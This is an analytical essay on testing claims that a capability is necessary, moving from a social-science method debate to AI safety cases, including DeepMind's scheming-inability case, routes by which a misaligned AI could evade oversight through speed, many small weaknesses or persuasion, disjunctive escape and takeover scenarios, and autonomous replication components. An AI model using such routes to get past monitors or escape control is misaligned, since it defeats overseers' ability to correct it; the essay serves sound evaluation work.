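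His target was Schneider and Wagemann's procedure for handling gaps in the data. Their example compares 18 European countries between the world wars on five yes-or-no conditions: whether each country was economically developed, urbanized, literate, industrialized and politically stable. The outcome is whether democracy survived. Only nine of the 32 possible combinations of conditions occurred. To get a simpler formula, researchers using QCA can assume that democracy would have survived under some of the 23 missing combinations. Schneider and Wagemann forbid assumptions that contradict a necessary condition. If literacy was necessary, for example, researchers can't assume that democracy would have survived in a country without it.

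Schneider and Wagemann had named two necessary conditions, literacy and stability. Thiem searched for every minimal requirement with a consistency of at least 0.9, including disjunctions, and found eight. He treated all eight as binding, and together they ruled out every missing combination. The procedure therefore allowed no simplification, although its purpose was to produce better simplified formulas.

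Thiem reanalysed 36 outcomes from 21 published studies. No simplifying assumptions remained for 29 (91%) of the 32 outcomes he could assess. The published studies had rarely reported more than two necessary conditions for an outcome. A study of gender balance in political parties had reported none for one outcome, while Thiem counted 253 at the same threshold of 0.9.

Thiem reads the 253 disjunctions as evidence that researchers ignore requirements that their own definition of necessity includes. They can also be read as evidence of how easily a computer can find disjunctions that fit, which is the same problem as with the Tuesday requirement.

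### Schneider's three standards

In *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, Schneider (2018) replied that fit alone doesn't make a claim of necessity meaningful. He calls researchers who share his view "realists" and those who want QCA to follow formal logic strictly "idealists". The realists' standards are consistency, relevance and conceptual meaning.

Schneider objects that Thiem lowered the consistency threshold to 0.75 when he reanalysed the published studies. Thiem argued that every statement of necessity is logically equivalent to a statement of sufficiency, for which 0.75 is acceptable. Schneider replies that the textbooks Thiem cites recommend at least 0.9 for necessity. The eight requirements for democracy and the 253 for gender balance had all passed at 0.9, which weakens Schneider's objection.

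His argument about relevance is stronger. One of Thiem's eight requirements was that a country be economically developed or not urbanized. Its consistency is 0.96 for the survival of democracy and 0.95 for its breakdown. Since every country's democracy either survived or broke down, a condition that is necessary for both has to be present everywhere, or nearly so, and it can't explain why one country differs from another. Its relevance for survival is only 0.18. (The headings for coverage and relevance seem to be swapped in Schneider's table, since his text gives 0.51 as the coverage.)

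Thiem could accept all this without contradiction. Oxygen is necessary both for winning a race and for losing it, so the requirement is true but useless for predicting who wins. Schneider's example is therefore a reason not to rely on such requirements, but it doesn't refute Thiem's definition.

An evaluator can run the same check by calculating how often *failures* meet the requirement. In the invented data, 101 of 161 failures (63%) meet "A, B or C", so it is far from necessary for failure. The longest trade-policy requirement does badly on this check, because the 24 administrations that didn't liberalize all met it, as did the 37 that did. It would fail the standard that Schneider defended five years later.

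Under Schneider's standard of conceptual meaning, the researcher must be able to name the factor that the alternatives have in common. Each alternative is a SUIN condition, a sufficient part of something necessary, and he considers a claim of necessity meaningless until the researcher says what that something is. Of the ten requirements he examined for the survival of democracy, four passed the test of relevance. One was "developed, urbanized or industrialized", which he suggests might stand for a modernized society. Using it in the disputed procedure gave the simplest formula, not the unsimplified one that Thiem had predicted.

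He adds that none of the ten requirements prevents all simplification by itself, so the effect depends on imposing them together. Combining requirements is legitimate if they have no exceptions, since an outcome that needs P and needs Q also needs both. Exceptions make combining them risky, because they can add up. Two requirements might each be missing in 3 of 39 successes, which gives each a consistency of 0.923. If those are six different successes, only 33 of 39 meet both requirements, and the consistency of the combination falls to 0.846. In one of the published data sets, Thiem's method produced eight requirements at the 0.75 threshold that no case could meet all at once.

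### How often the idealists' standard works

Idealists see no need to search separately for necessary conditions. They follow the kind of regularity theory that Baumgartner and Falk develop, on which a correct QCA formula already lists routes without superfluous parts, and this protects against some padding.

Schneider tested how often real data yield such a formula. He analyzed the 21 data sets from Thiem's reanalysis for both the outcome and its absence, at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.75, for a total of 84 analyses. An analysis passed if the whole disjunction was consistent enough to count as necessary, each combination was consistent enough to count as sufficient, and no other formula fitted the data equally well. Only 17 of the 84 (20%) passed, or 13 without one unusual data set in which a single condition fitted perfectly. In the study of interwar democracy, the best formula covered only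 0.714 of the outcome.

Schneider concludes that the idealists' approach is impractical for most social science. An idealist could answer that the other 67 analyses don't justify causal conclusions, perhaps because the data omit important conditions or contain too many errors. A strict test can be right even if most data fail it. But an evaluator who has to decide about a system now can't wait for perfect data, and Schneider is right that idealists had said little about what to do in the meantime.

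The wider argument continued in a special issue of the journal *Quality & Quantity*, described in a notice from COMPASSS, a network of researchers who use such methods (*Special issue of Quality & Quantity on QCA and causation*, 2021). According to the notice, Baumgartner judged QCA's types of formula by how well they find sufficient conditions that are minimal and robust, while Álamos-Concha and colleagues preferred the unsimplified formula for studies that also trace mechanisms within cases. In their *Introduction* (2022), Haesebrouck and Thomann ask how far the debate has been linked to any theory of causation.

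Researchers on the formal side have also worked on imperfect data, which answers part of Schneider's complaint. De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, points out that the standard measures leave out relevant evidence. If A is necessary for success, runs without A should fail, so each such failure supports the claim, but the consistency of necessity is calculated only from successes. De Souter therefore adds the share of cases without the condition that also lack the outcome, and in her simulations the added measures helped identify correct formulas. In the invented data, this share is 80 of 83 for A, 68 of 69 for "A or B", and 60 of 60 for "A, B or C". For the longest trade-policy requirement it is 0 of 0, so there is no evidence of this kind.

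De Souter and Baumgartner argued in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis* (2025) that the standard measures are unreliable when a condition or an outcome is very common or very rare. This particularly affects requirements that list many alternatives, because they are often very common conditions. In April 2025, the University of Bergen announced a version of the coincidence analysis software with six more measures.

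An evaluator can use Thiem's definition to determine whether a requirement is true of the data, and Schneider's standards to judge whether it is likely to remain true and whether it rules anything out. A true requirement can support an inability argument even if nobody can name what its alternatives have in common. An agent that lacks all of A, B, C and E will fail if the task really requires at least one of them. Schneider's standards matter more when the list comes from a search through a small data set, as it usually will.

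Applying his standards still takes judgement. He treats a relevance below 0.5 as low. That cutoff would reject the team's "A, B or C", at 0.37, and narrowly accept the refuted claim about A, at 0.51. "A, B or C" has low relevance because many agents tried one of the three and still failed, for example when their exploit didn't work or they couldn't move through the network. That doesn't make the requirement trivial, because the 50 failures on the network without any of the three are better evidence that it matters than any score based on what agents chose to do.

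### Choosing how to revise the claim

| What the evidence shows | What to do with the claim |
|---|---|
| Agents succeed just as often without A, even with every known substitute removed | Drop it |
| New successes keep requiring new alternatives, and almost every failure meets the requirement too | Drop it |
| The exceptions come only from a setting that evaluators can recognise in advance | Narrow its scope |
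| A substitute passes all three of Schneider and Rohlfing's tests | Add the alternative |
| The alternatives do the same job, and evaluators can observe directly whether an agent has done it | Name the higher-order requirement |

Narrowing the scope is tempting to an evaluator who has already relied on the original claim, because it keeps that claim intact. The new limit should describe the setting without mentioning how the run ended. "Networks without exposed credentials and with a help desk that refuses every request" is acceptable, because someone can check those conditions before an attack. "Networks where agents have to write exploits" only repeats the claim. The limit also has to fit the systems the claim will be applied to. If those systems contain exposed passwords, the team should add credentials to the list of capabilities instead of narrowing the scope.

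Before adding an alternative, the team should consider how much evidence supports it. Two deviant successes and an experiment support adding credentials, but only one success and its replays support adding persuasion. That is enough to add persuasion provisionally, because leaving out a real alternative would make an inability argument unsafe, while including a false one mainly makes the requirement weaker than it could be.

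A name for the higher-order requirement covers more than the list does. "Access to the network" includes exploits, credentials and persuasion, but also ways in that the team hasn't seen. A good name needs a test that doesn't depend on the list. The team can test for access by checking whether an agent has run a command inside the network, without knowing how it got there. In the trade example, "conducive economic environment" has no such test. Researchers identify it by growth, inflation and the exchange rate, so they could stretch the term to include anything the next exception happened to have.

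A name can also be too broad. "Some way of getting the data" would cover the outside backup and every other route, but any agent that succeeds has it by definition, and no component test could show that an agent lacks it before the agent fails the task.

Schneider treats the alternatives as part of the definition of the higher-order concept, connected to the outcome by meaning rather than cause. This fits "modernized society" better than access. An agent writes an exploit to get access, and the exploit may not work, so writing one isn't part of what access means. An agent with a broken exploit meets "A, B or C" as the coders recorded it, but doesn't have access. For harmful tasks, it is therefore better to record both whether the agent used an alternative and whether that achieved the function.

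### Testing the revised claim on fresh runs

The team chose its list to fit the 39 successes, so it is no evidence of completeness that all 39 fit. The team has to test the revised claim on runs it did not use to write the claim.

Before the runs start, the team should settle the list of alternative capabilities, the definition of each one and the kinds of network the claim covers. It should also decide how it will handle an exception. Otherwise it can reclassify an awkward run afterwards, for example by calling a guessed password a "found" one.

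If none of the new successes is an exception, the result is stronger the more successes there are. With 59 successes, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of successes under these conditions fall outside the list. With only 20, up to about 14% could. Getting 59 successes would take about 300 runs at the original success rate of 39 in 200. These limits assume independent runs and apply only to the tested conditions, so a different network could allow a route that the tests never exposed.

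Fresh runs would probably expose a coincidence quickly. If Tuesdays had nothing to do with success and the team ran its agents equally often on all five weekdays, about four in five of the new successes without an exploit would happen on days other than Tuesday. The team should also test each real alternative separately, on networks where it is the only way in. This matters most for persuasion, because only one success in the original data depended on it.

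If an exception appears, the team should put it through the same checks as the first five deviant runs. The team may then add another alternative to the list, but it needs to test the longer list on another fresh set of runs, because the runs that prompted the addition can't also confirm it. The team can avoid adding alternatives indefinitely by agreeing on a limit in advance, such as dropping the claim if two successive sets each require a new alternative.

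The higher-order requirement allows a further test that the list doesn't. The team can start some agents on a stolen laptop that is already logged in to the network (G), a way in that isn't on the list. If access is what agents need, these agents should succeed without A, B or C about as often as others that have got in. Their success would contradict the list but support the higher-order requirement. If an agent got the data from the outside backup without entering the network, that would contradict both.

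## Necessary capabilities claimed in AI risk arguments, and the counterexamples

The imaginary team can rerun its intrusion, but nobody can rerun a billion-dollar disaster. Researchers who claim that such a disaster requires a certain capability therefore have to rely on analogies, threat models and a few real cases. Counterexamples to these claims need the same checks as a deviant run, and the result often depends on the exact wording of the claim.

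### DeepMind's claim about stealth and situational awareness

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could cause severe harm only if it had two capabilities. The first was basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how companies deploy and oversee AI models and using that knowledge to reach a goal. The second was stealth at the level of top humans. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

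DeepMind bases its claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid groupthink. They then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, searched for counterexamples and checked whether the cited sources supported the claims. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

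The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's bias towards its own argument. This is a good way to find gaps in the argument, but it doesn't show how likely they are to matter in practice. The reviewers also judged the case by the standards for deploying a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a deployment decision or meant it as research.

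DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance about security risks.

### Three human cases

The review's two main counterexamples are accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, and the reviewers concluded that access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm.

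They name a third case, the French bank Société Générale, without describing it. In 2008, the bank lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders built up huge unauthorised positions and hid them with fictitious trades.

| | CrowdStrike | Knight Capital | Société Générale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above $1 billion | Yes, by the review's estimate | No | Yes |
| Deliberate deception | No | No | Yes |
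| Stealth | Unused | Unused | Used, at a disputable level |
| Evidence about situational awareness | None | None | None |

Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold, so by their definition it wasn't severe. For CrowdStrike, they give an estimate of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the figure in the headline of the article they cite, "up to £2.3bn", is an upper estimate. The worldwide loss probably still exceeded $1 billion, since the UK was only one of the countries affected.

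None of the cases shows that severe harm is possible without situational awareness. The people involved had the human equivalent, since they knew who employed them and roughly how their work was supervised. At most, the cases count against the claim that stealth is necessary.

Whether the accidents count as counterexamples depends on the claim. One premise of DeepMind's argument is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. As worded, this premise covers accidents, so the CrowdStrike outage contradicts it. But the surrounding text is about people who sabotage a company or take it over, so DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm without changing what it probably meant.

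The conclusion is similarly ambiguous. The paper's text mostly discusses severe harm *via scheming*, but the claim in its diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording intentionally, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Only the broader wording covers harmful mistakes by an AI and makes human accidents at least relevant.

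### From an accident to sabotage

An accident can still show that a route is open to someone who wants to cause harm. CrowdStrike's checks let a faulty update through, and they would presumably have missed the same fault if an employee had introduced it on purpose. The employee would have had to behave normally until the release, but this takes far less stealth than fooling a determined investigator for months.

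This inference has two limits. First, companies release enormous numbers of updates and very few cause a disaster, so an accident may reflect a rare combination of faults that happened to get through. Second, a saboteur would have to find such a combination deliberately. The case shows that the harm is possible without much stealth, but not how reliably anyone could repeat it.

How long a saboteur must stay hidden also depends on its goal. Someone who wants to cause one disaster needs to stay hidden only until it happens. An AI that wants to keep operating afterwards may have to stay hidden for much longer, so DeepMind's demanding threshold for stealth is more plausible for that AI.

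I think the Société Générale case is a better counterexample than either accident, even though the reviewers say little about it. The loss was large enough, and the trader deliberately deceived his employer, although he was trying to make money rather than damage the bank. The case suggests that a person can get past ordinary oversight without being one of a few exceptionally skilled deceivers. It doesn't show that stealth is unnecessary, because the trader used it.

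A defender could reply that anyone who hides positions of that size must have top human-level stealth, since DeepMind never defined the term precisely enough to rule this out. But if success itself proves stealth, no case could contradict the claim unless someone had measured the person's stealth beforehand.

The claim also cannot be tested directly, because no AI system is publicly known to have caused harm on this scale by scheming, with or without the two capabilities. The consistency of necessity would be 0 divided by 0. Neither DeepMind nor the reviewers can therefore cite a success, typical or deviant, as evidence for their position.

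### Speed, volume and supplied information

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four new colleagues published *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, in which they try to apply DeepMind's argument to an imaginary robot company. One of their objections, which they rate as highly severe and unresolved, is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, however visible its actions are.

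DeepMind had already listed this objection among the possible weaknesses of its own case, along with the possibility that AI agents get more opportunities to cause harm than employees do. The follow-up shares authors with the review, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

The Knight Capital case supports this objection better than it supports the one the reviewers cited it for. For 45 minutes, the software sent about 1,500 orders a second in full view of the market and lost more than $10 million a minute. At the same average rate, the loss would have passed $1 billion after about 98 minutes. Concealment wasn't needed, because the people who could have stopped the software didn't do so in time.

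Speed can replace stealth only where actions take effect before anyone approves them. The robot company therefore blocks the agent's code until the code passes a set of checks, so an agent that writes code a thousand times faster still has to wait. The same precaution could make a trading system useless if it needs to act within milliseconds.

Introducing many weaknesses may also substitute for skill at hiding them. The reviewers argue that an AI could put so many small weaknesses into a company's safety software that people couldn't reliably check them all, even if none were well hidden. A model might also persuade employees to relax their controls. In DeepMind's own tests, according to the review, models influenced people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

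Situational awareness may have substitutes too. A prompt, a stored document or a tool can supply information that the model would otherwise have to infer. According to the follow-up, an agent could also try different configurations until one works, without understanding why it does.

The reviewers give three invented scenarios in which an employee creates the danger by mistake. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to those that serve customers. The agent changes some settings, the automatic tests pass and a colleague approves the change. Under heavier use, the new settings cause a failure that spreads to payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers list the ability to write and modify code as necessary for this scenario, and stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary.

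They consider all three scenarios moderately plausible without further protection. Plausible scenarios are weaker evidence than completed harms, but they are a reasonable objection to the claim that *every* route needs stealth, because anyone who makes it has to explain why these scenarios would fail.

### What survives of DeepMind's claim

The claim that situational awareness is necessary is most defensible when limited to scheming, since an AI can hardly work covertly against its overseers without some idea that it has overseers. But this limit makes the claim true almost by definition, and the claim then doesn't rule out an AI without situational awareness causing harm in another way.

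The review found a similar problem in DeepMind's evidence. One of the two sources it cited as expert consensus describes how a model might deceive its overseers. This supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but it doesn't set a minimum. The other source also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers reward it.

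The part about stealth survives in a weaker form. Against overseers who are attentive, quick enough and able to understand the work, a schemer probably needs considerable stealth. Whether it needs the stealth of a top human is unknown. For a less closely supervised system, the requirement becomes disjunctive:

| Higher-order requirement | Capability that DeepMind named | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
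| Completing the harm before anyone stops it | Top human-level stealth | Speed, volume, technical skill beyond the overseers' understanding, persuasion |
| Having the information needed to cause it | Basic situational awareness | Information supplied by people or tools, repeated trial and error |

Each entry in the last two columns is a SUIN condition if it is enough to meet the requirement in its row in the given setting. Both lists are open to additions. DeepMind had already named several substitutes for stealth, and the reviewers found more after a brief search.

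The first requirement is true by definition, since every completed harm is one that nobody stopped in time. Like "access to the network", it needs a test of its own. The follow-up proposes one that drops DeepMind's comparison with human employees and measures what share of deliberately planted harmful changes the company's checks would catch before the code enters the product. The imagined adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many changes.

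That test measures the company's controls, not a missing capability in the model. The authors have no results from it yet, so they haven't shown that the target has been met. They argue that DeepMind's case also depended on controls, because it assumed a certain quality of oversight. A customer who buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's oversight with it. Many customers would also want protection from smaller losses. The imaginary robot company's limit is $10 million, and Knight's loss was 46 times that.

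The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the capabilities had weaknesses. Nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. A model could fail them because it was bad at using tools or gave up too early, even if it was situationally aware. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the capabilities in real use.

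The follow-up predicts that arguments of this kind will soon stop working for the most capable systems anyway. It cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents showed both stealth and situational awareness. By that description, the incident was closer to a typical success than a deviant one, so it is evidence that newer models have these capabilities, not that harm can happen without them.

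### DeepMind's position since the review

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a reply. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness together. According to an updated post by Google DeepMind (2025), the company introduced such levels on 17 April 2026. That was ten days before the date on the review, so the change can't be a response to the published version.

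Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's safety team now uses the tests to assess what a model could do if nobody monitored it, and whether it could evade monitors when a task requires difficult reasoning. They don't mention the review or its counterexamples.

The second purpose involves another claim of necessity. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve difficult problems, which gives a monitor something to read. They accept that written reasoning is often misleading on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, and that their argument shows only that the text contains the relevant information, not that people can understand it.

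This claim is narrower and easier to test than the original, since researchers can prevent a model from writing out its reasoning and see whether it still solves the problem. But it doesn't cover the kind of case in which the accidents occurred. A damaging change to a setting may be easy to make, and a model that needed only one such change might not have to reason about it in writing.

### Hands-on experience in the laboratory

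A much older claim is that tacit knowledge is necessary, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the concept. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published information alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

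In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which could disappear if nobody practised it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* makes a related argument about biological weapons, based on the difficulties of past state and terrorist programmes. If these authors are right, an AI model that can only supply text leaves the hardest part of the work to the user.

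In a 2025 paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that tacit knowledge is necessary. They pointed to people who had completed complex technical work without formal expertise, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack.

That case has two weaknesses as a counterexample. Making explosives isn't biology, so the claim about biological work may not cover it. A person without formal expertise may also have acquired practical skill by the time he succeeds, so although the case shows that nobody had to train him, it doesn't show that he succeeded without the skill.

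A randomised trial by Hong and co-authors, published in February 2026, provides more systematic evidence. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks chosen to resemble parts of dangerous work. Some could use language models, and the others could use only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

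The trial was designed to measure how much language models help, but so few people finished that it can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. It also used models from mid-2025. Still, five of the nine novices who finished had only the internet, so a novice doesn't need a language model to complete this sequence. The nine completions also seem to contradict the claim that hands-on experience is necessary.

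The second conclusion depends on when the experience has to be present. The participants lacked it when they started, but they then spent weeks practising in a laboratory. By the time the nine finished, they may have had exactly the skill that the claim requires. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- Nobody can complete the sequence without experience gained *before* starting. The nine finishers contradict this, provided that they really were novices.
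- Nobody can complete it without practical skill *at the time of success*. The nine finishers don't contradict this, because nobody has shown that they still lacked the skill.

A component test could help separate the two. Researchers could score everyone's practical skill on a harmless exercise at the start, at regular intervals and just before the final task. If the finishers improved much more than the rest, they probably acquired the skill during the study. If some finishers still scored as low as on the first day, they would be real deviant successes. A high score at the start would suggest the recruiters had missed some earlier experience.

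Luck is another possibility, which researchers could check by having the finishers repeat the sequence with fresh materials.

Overall, 5.9% of the novices finished, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 11%. This is consistent with practical skill being a serious obstacle. The figure does not measure the success rate of would-be attackers, however. The participants had a working laboratory and legal supplies, which many attackers would lack, while a determined attacker might persist for far longer than the trial allowed. The tasks also represented only part of the work.

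The higher-order requirement is probably that someone or something carries out the physical steps competently. Earlier experience, practice during the project, a skilled accomplice or suitable automation would meet it. Each is a SUIN condition if it is enough for competent work, and new equipment could add to the list. The requirement still isn't trivial, because researchers can score the quality of practical work without waiting to see whether a harmful project succeeds.

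The difference between the two claims greatly affects an assessment of danger. A lack of experienced people would be a barrier if the experience had to come first, but it mainly causes delay and a high rate of failure if people can acquire enough experience along the way.

### Scenarios that start as lists of alternatives

Some writers on AI risk list several routes to harm instead of looking for a single necessary capability. Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* is an early example. Earlier work had concentrated on superintelligent AI, which would far surpass humans in general intelligence. Sotala argued that an AI could become dangerous in several ways, some of which don't require superintelligence.

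According to the chapter, an AI could become dangerously capable by improving itself rapidly or by being very good at one crucial skill, such as hacking. A group of AIs could become powerful together, or people could gradually hand over power. An AI could gain autonomy by persuading someone to release it or by escaping through a technical flaw, or its owners might release it voluntarily, for instance because of competition. It might also stay formally contained while people followed its advice so closely that it was in control anyway.

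Sotala called the scenarios disjunctive, but together they have the same form as "(A or B or C) and D". An AI needs both some dangerous capability and some kind of autonomy, and each can come about in several ways. Each of these ways is a SUIN condition. A long list of ways to escape therefore doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely, because an AI that escapes without any dangerous capability can't cause one.

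Neither of Sotala's lists is exhaustive, and a higher-order requirement such as "autonomy" can be stretched to cover more cases. An AI that stays in its container but controls events through its advice is autonomous only in a broad sense. If autonomy covers every situation in which an AI has enough influence to cause a catastrophe, then it is necessary by definition. If an evaluator instead defines it as the ability to carry out consequential actions without a person's approval, the contained adviser is an exception to the requirement.

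A more recent account includes routes that don't require autonomy, even broadly defined. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss harmful human use, organisational failure and competition between developers alongside misaligned AI. For the route through an autonomous AI, they list capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They warn that this list isn't a universal checklist, because people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

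Human misuse therefore affects Sotala's requirements as the outside backup affected the invented intrusion. Autonomy is not required for AI catastrophes in general, only for those in which an AI acts on its own. Showing that a system lacks autonomy addresses only part of the list. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude that blocking one pathway leaves others to examine.

Their list isn't closed either, but they ask for evidence on every step of a route. For example, a severe disaster wouldn't necessarily cause human extinction, since people live in many different places and some could adapt or recover. Disjunctive claims make it easy to count a scenario as a route when only its first step has any support, and asking for evidence on every step guards against this.

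### The components of autonomous replication

Research on autonomous replication comes closer to a complete list of necessary capabilities. The fear is that an AI agent will copy itself to other computers and keep running without human control. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the AI Security Institute, divides this task into four parts: obtaining resources such as money, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running copies on new computers, and keeping them running for a long time. The five models tested succeeded at many of the components, but the institute didn't consider any of them a credible threat.

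A list like this can look as though every part is a necessary capability. Some of the parts are necessary only as functions, because the agent may not have to perform them itself:

| Higher-order requirement | SUIN conditions | Is the list closed? |
|---|---|---|
| A usable copy of the weights | Stealing protected weights, using published weights, receiving them from a person | Probably close to it |
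| Computers to run on | Paying for them, taking them over, using ones that a person provides | Probably close to it |
| Continued operation | Avoiding discovery, recovering after a shutdown, operating where nobody intervenes | No |

The requirements in the first column follow almost directly from what replication means. A copy of a model needs weights and a computer to run, and it must keep running to last. The list is complete at this level, but only because of how replication is defined.

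An agent built on a model with published weights doesn't need to steal them to replicate, so failing a test of weight theft is no evidence about whether it could. An agent needs money only if it has to pay for computers. If it fails an identity check when it tries to rent one, it might still get one with a person's help.

The component tests can show which of these ways are open to a particular agent. To conclude that the agent can't replicate, an evaluator needs at least one row in which every way is closed, including any that depend on other people. For a model with published weights, the first row can't be that row.

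## Ruling out harm when there are several routes

A developer who claims that an agent can't replicate, or can't break into a network, is making an inability argument. Since 2024 these arguments have had a fairly standard structure. Testing the harm itself would be too dangerous, so the developer tests the agent on safer proxy tasks. Whether failure on those tasks rules out the harm depends on how the required capabilities combine and on whether the developer has missed a route to it.

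### From a feared harm to a proxy task

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out six claims that a developer has to defend:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attackers, has worked out how the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those strategies.
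3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training, for example on demonstrations of the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the system and its users.

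For example, a developer might fear that terrorists will ask a chatbot how to build a biological weapon. The proxy task could be to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about weapon development. If the chatbot fails even after fine-tuning, the developer concludes that its instructions wouldn't work.

The second claim is one of necessity: it assumes that every strategy on the list requires the ability that the proxy task measures. The sixth is about whether the list is complete enough. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some threats, so they recommend a margin of safety, which means showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the tasks. This margin protects against attackers who get somewhat more out of the system than the red team did. It protects less against attackers who take a different route, because a system that is far from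 able to write an exploit may be nearly able to persuade an employee to create an account.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied this approach to hacking. They start from the harm and identify the easiest ways it could happen, each defined by an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, an AI helps someone with little hacking skill find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are exercises in which the model must find a hidden flag, and the thresholds come from how well people at each skill level perform. Evaluators then run the tests and argue that they brought out the model's full ability.

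Each step needs a further claim that nothing important is missing. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review as evidence for the choice of attack scenarios. But they assume that they have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every main reason a test might underestimate a model. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so they rely on monitoring after release for those. They also mention in a footnote that fine-tuning on demonstrations may fail to reveal an ability if the model would succeed by a strategy the evaluators didn't think of.

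### Inability arguments in 2026

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as AI improved, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic still used such arguments in September 2026, but for fewer harms. Anthropic also relied much less on proxy tasks.

The clearest recent example is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process on its own. OpenAI assumes that this requires overcoming several bottlenecks, including designing new pathogens. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests related to biological design, so OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't Critical.

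| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and the scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. The argument also assumes that the model's design ability is necessary. If an expert could get a design from specialised software and needed the model only for the other steps, low scores on these four tests would do little to rule out harm.

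Anthropic could not make such an argument from test scores, because Mythos 5.1 exceeded benchmarks for notable capability on both automated tests related to new biological weapons (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026). Based on weaknesses experts had found, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, Anthropic still judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare specialists such work requires.

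Even if a model lacks the necessary judgement, a person could supply it. In one exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. This suggests that a generalist with a model can partly replace a specialist, though five teams are too few to be conclusive and the task was defending crops, not weapons work.

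For some other harms, developers no longer claim that their models are unable to help. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training produce *known* biological or chemical weapons, and relies on safeguards. OpenAI does the same for Astra at High, the lower of OpenAI's biological levels, and says the model has reached the Critical level in hacking.

Anthropic also no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research for these decisions, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It now relies mainly on its experience of using the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement about an earlier model, Opus 4.6, was based primarily on a survey of 16 employees. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

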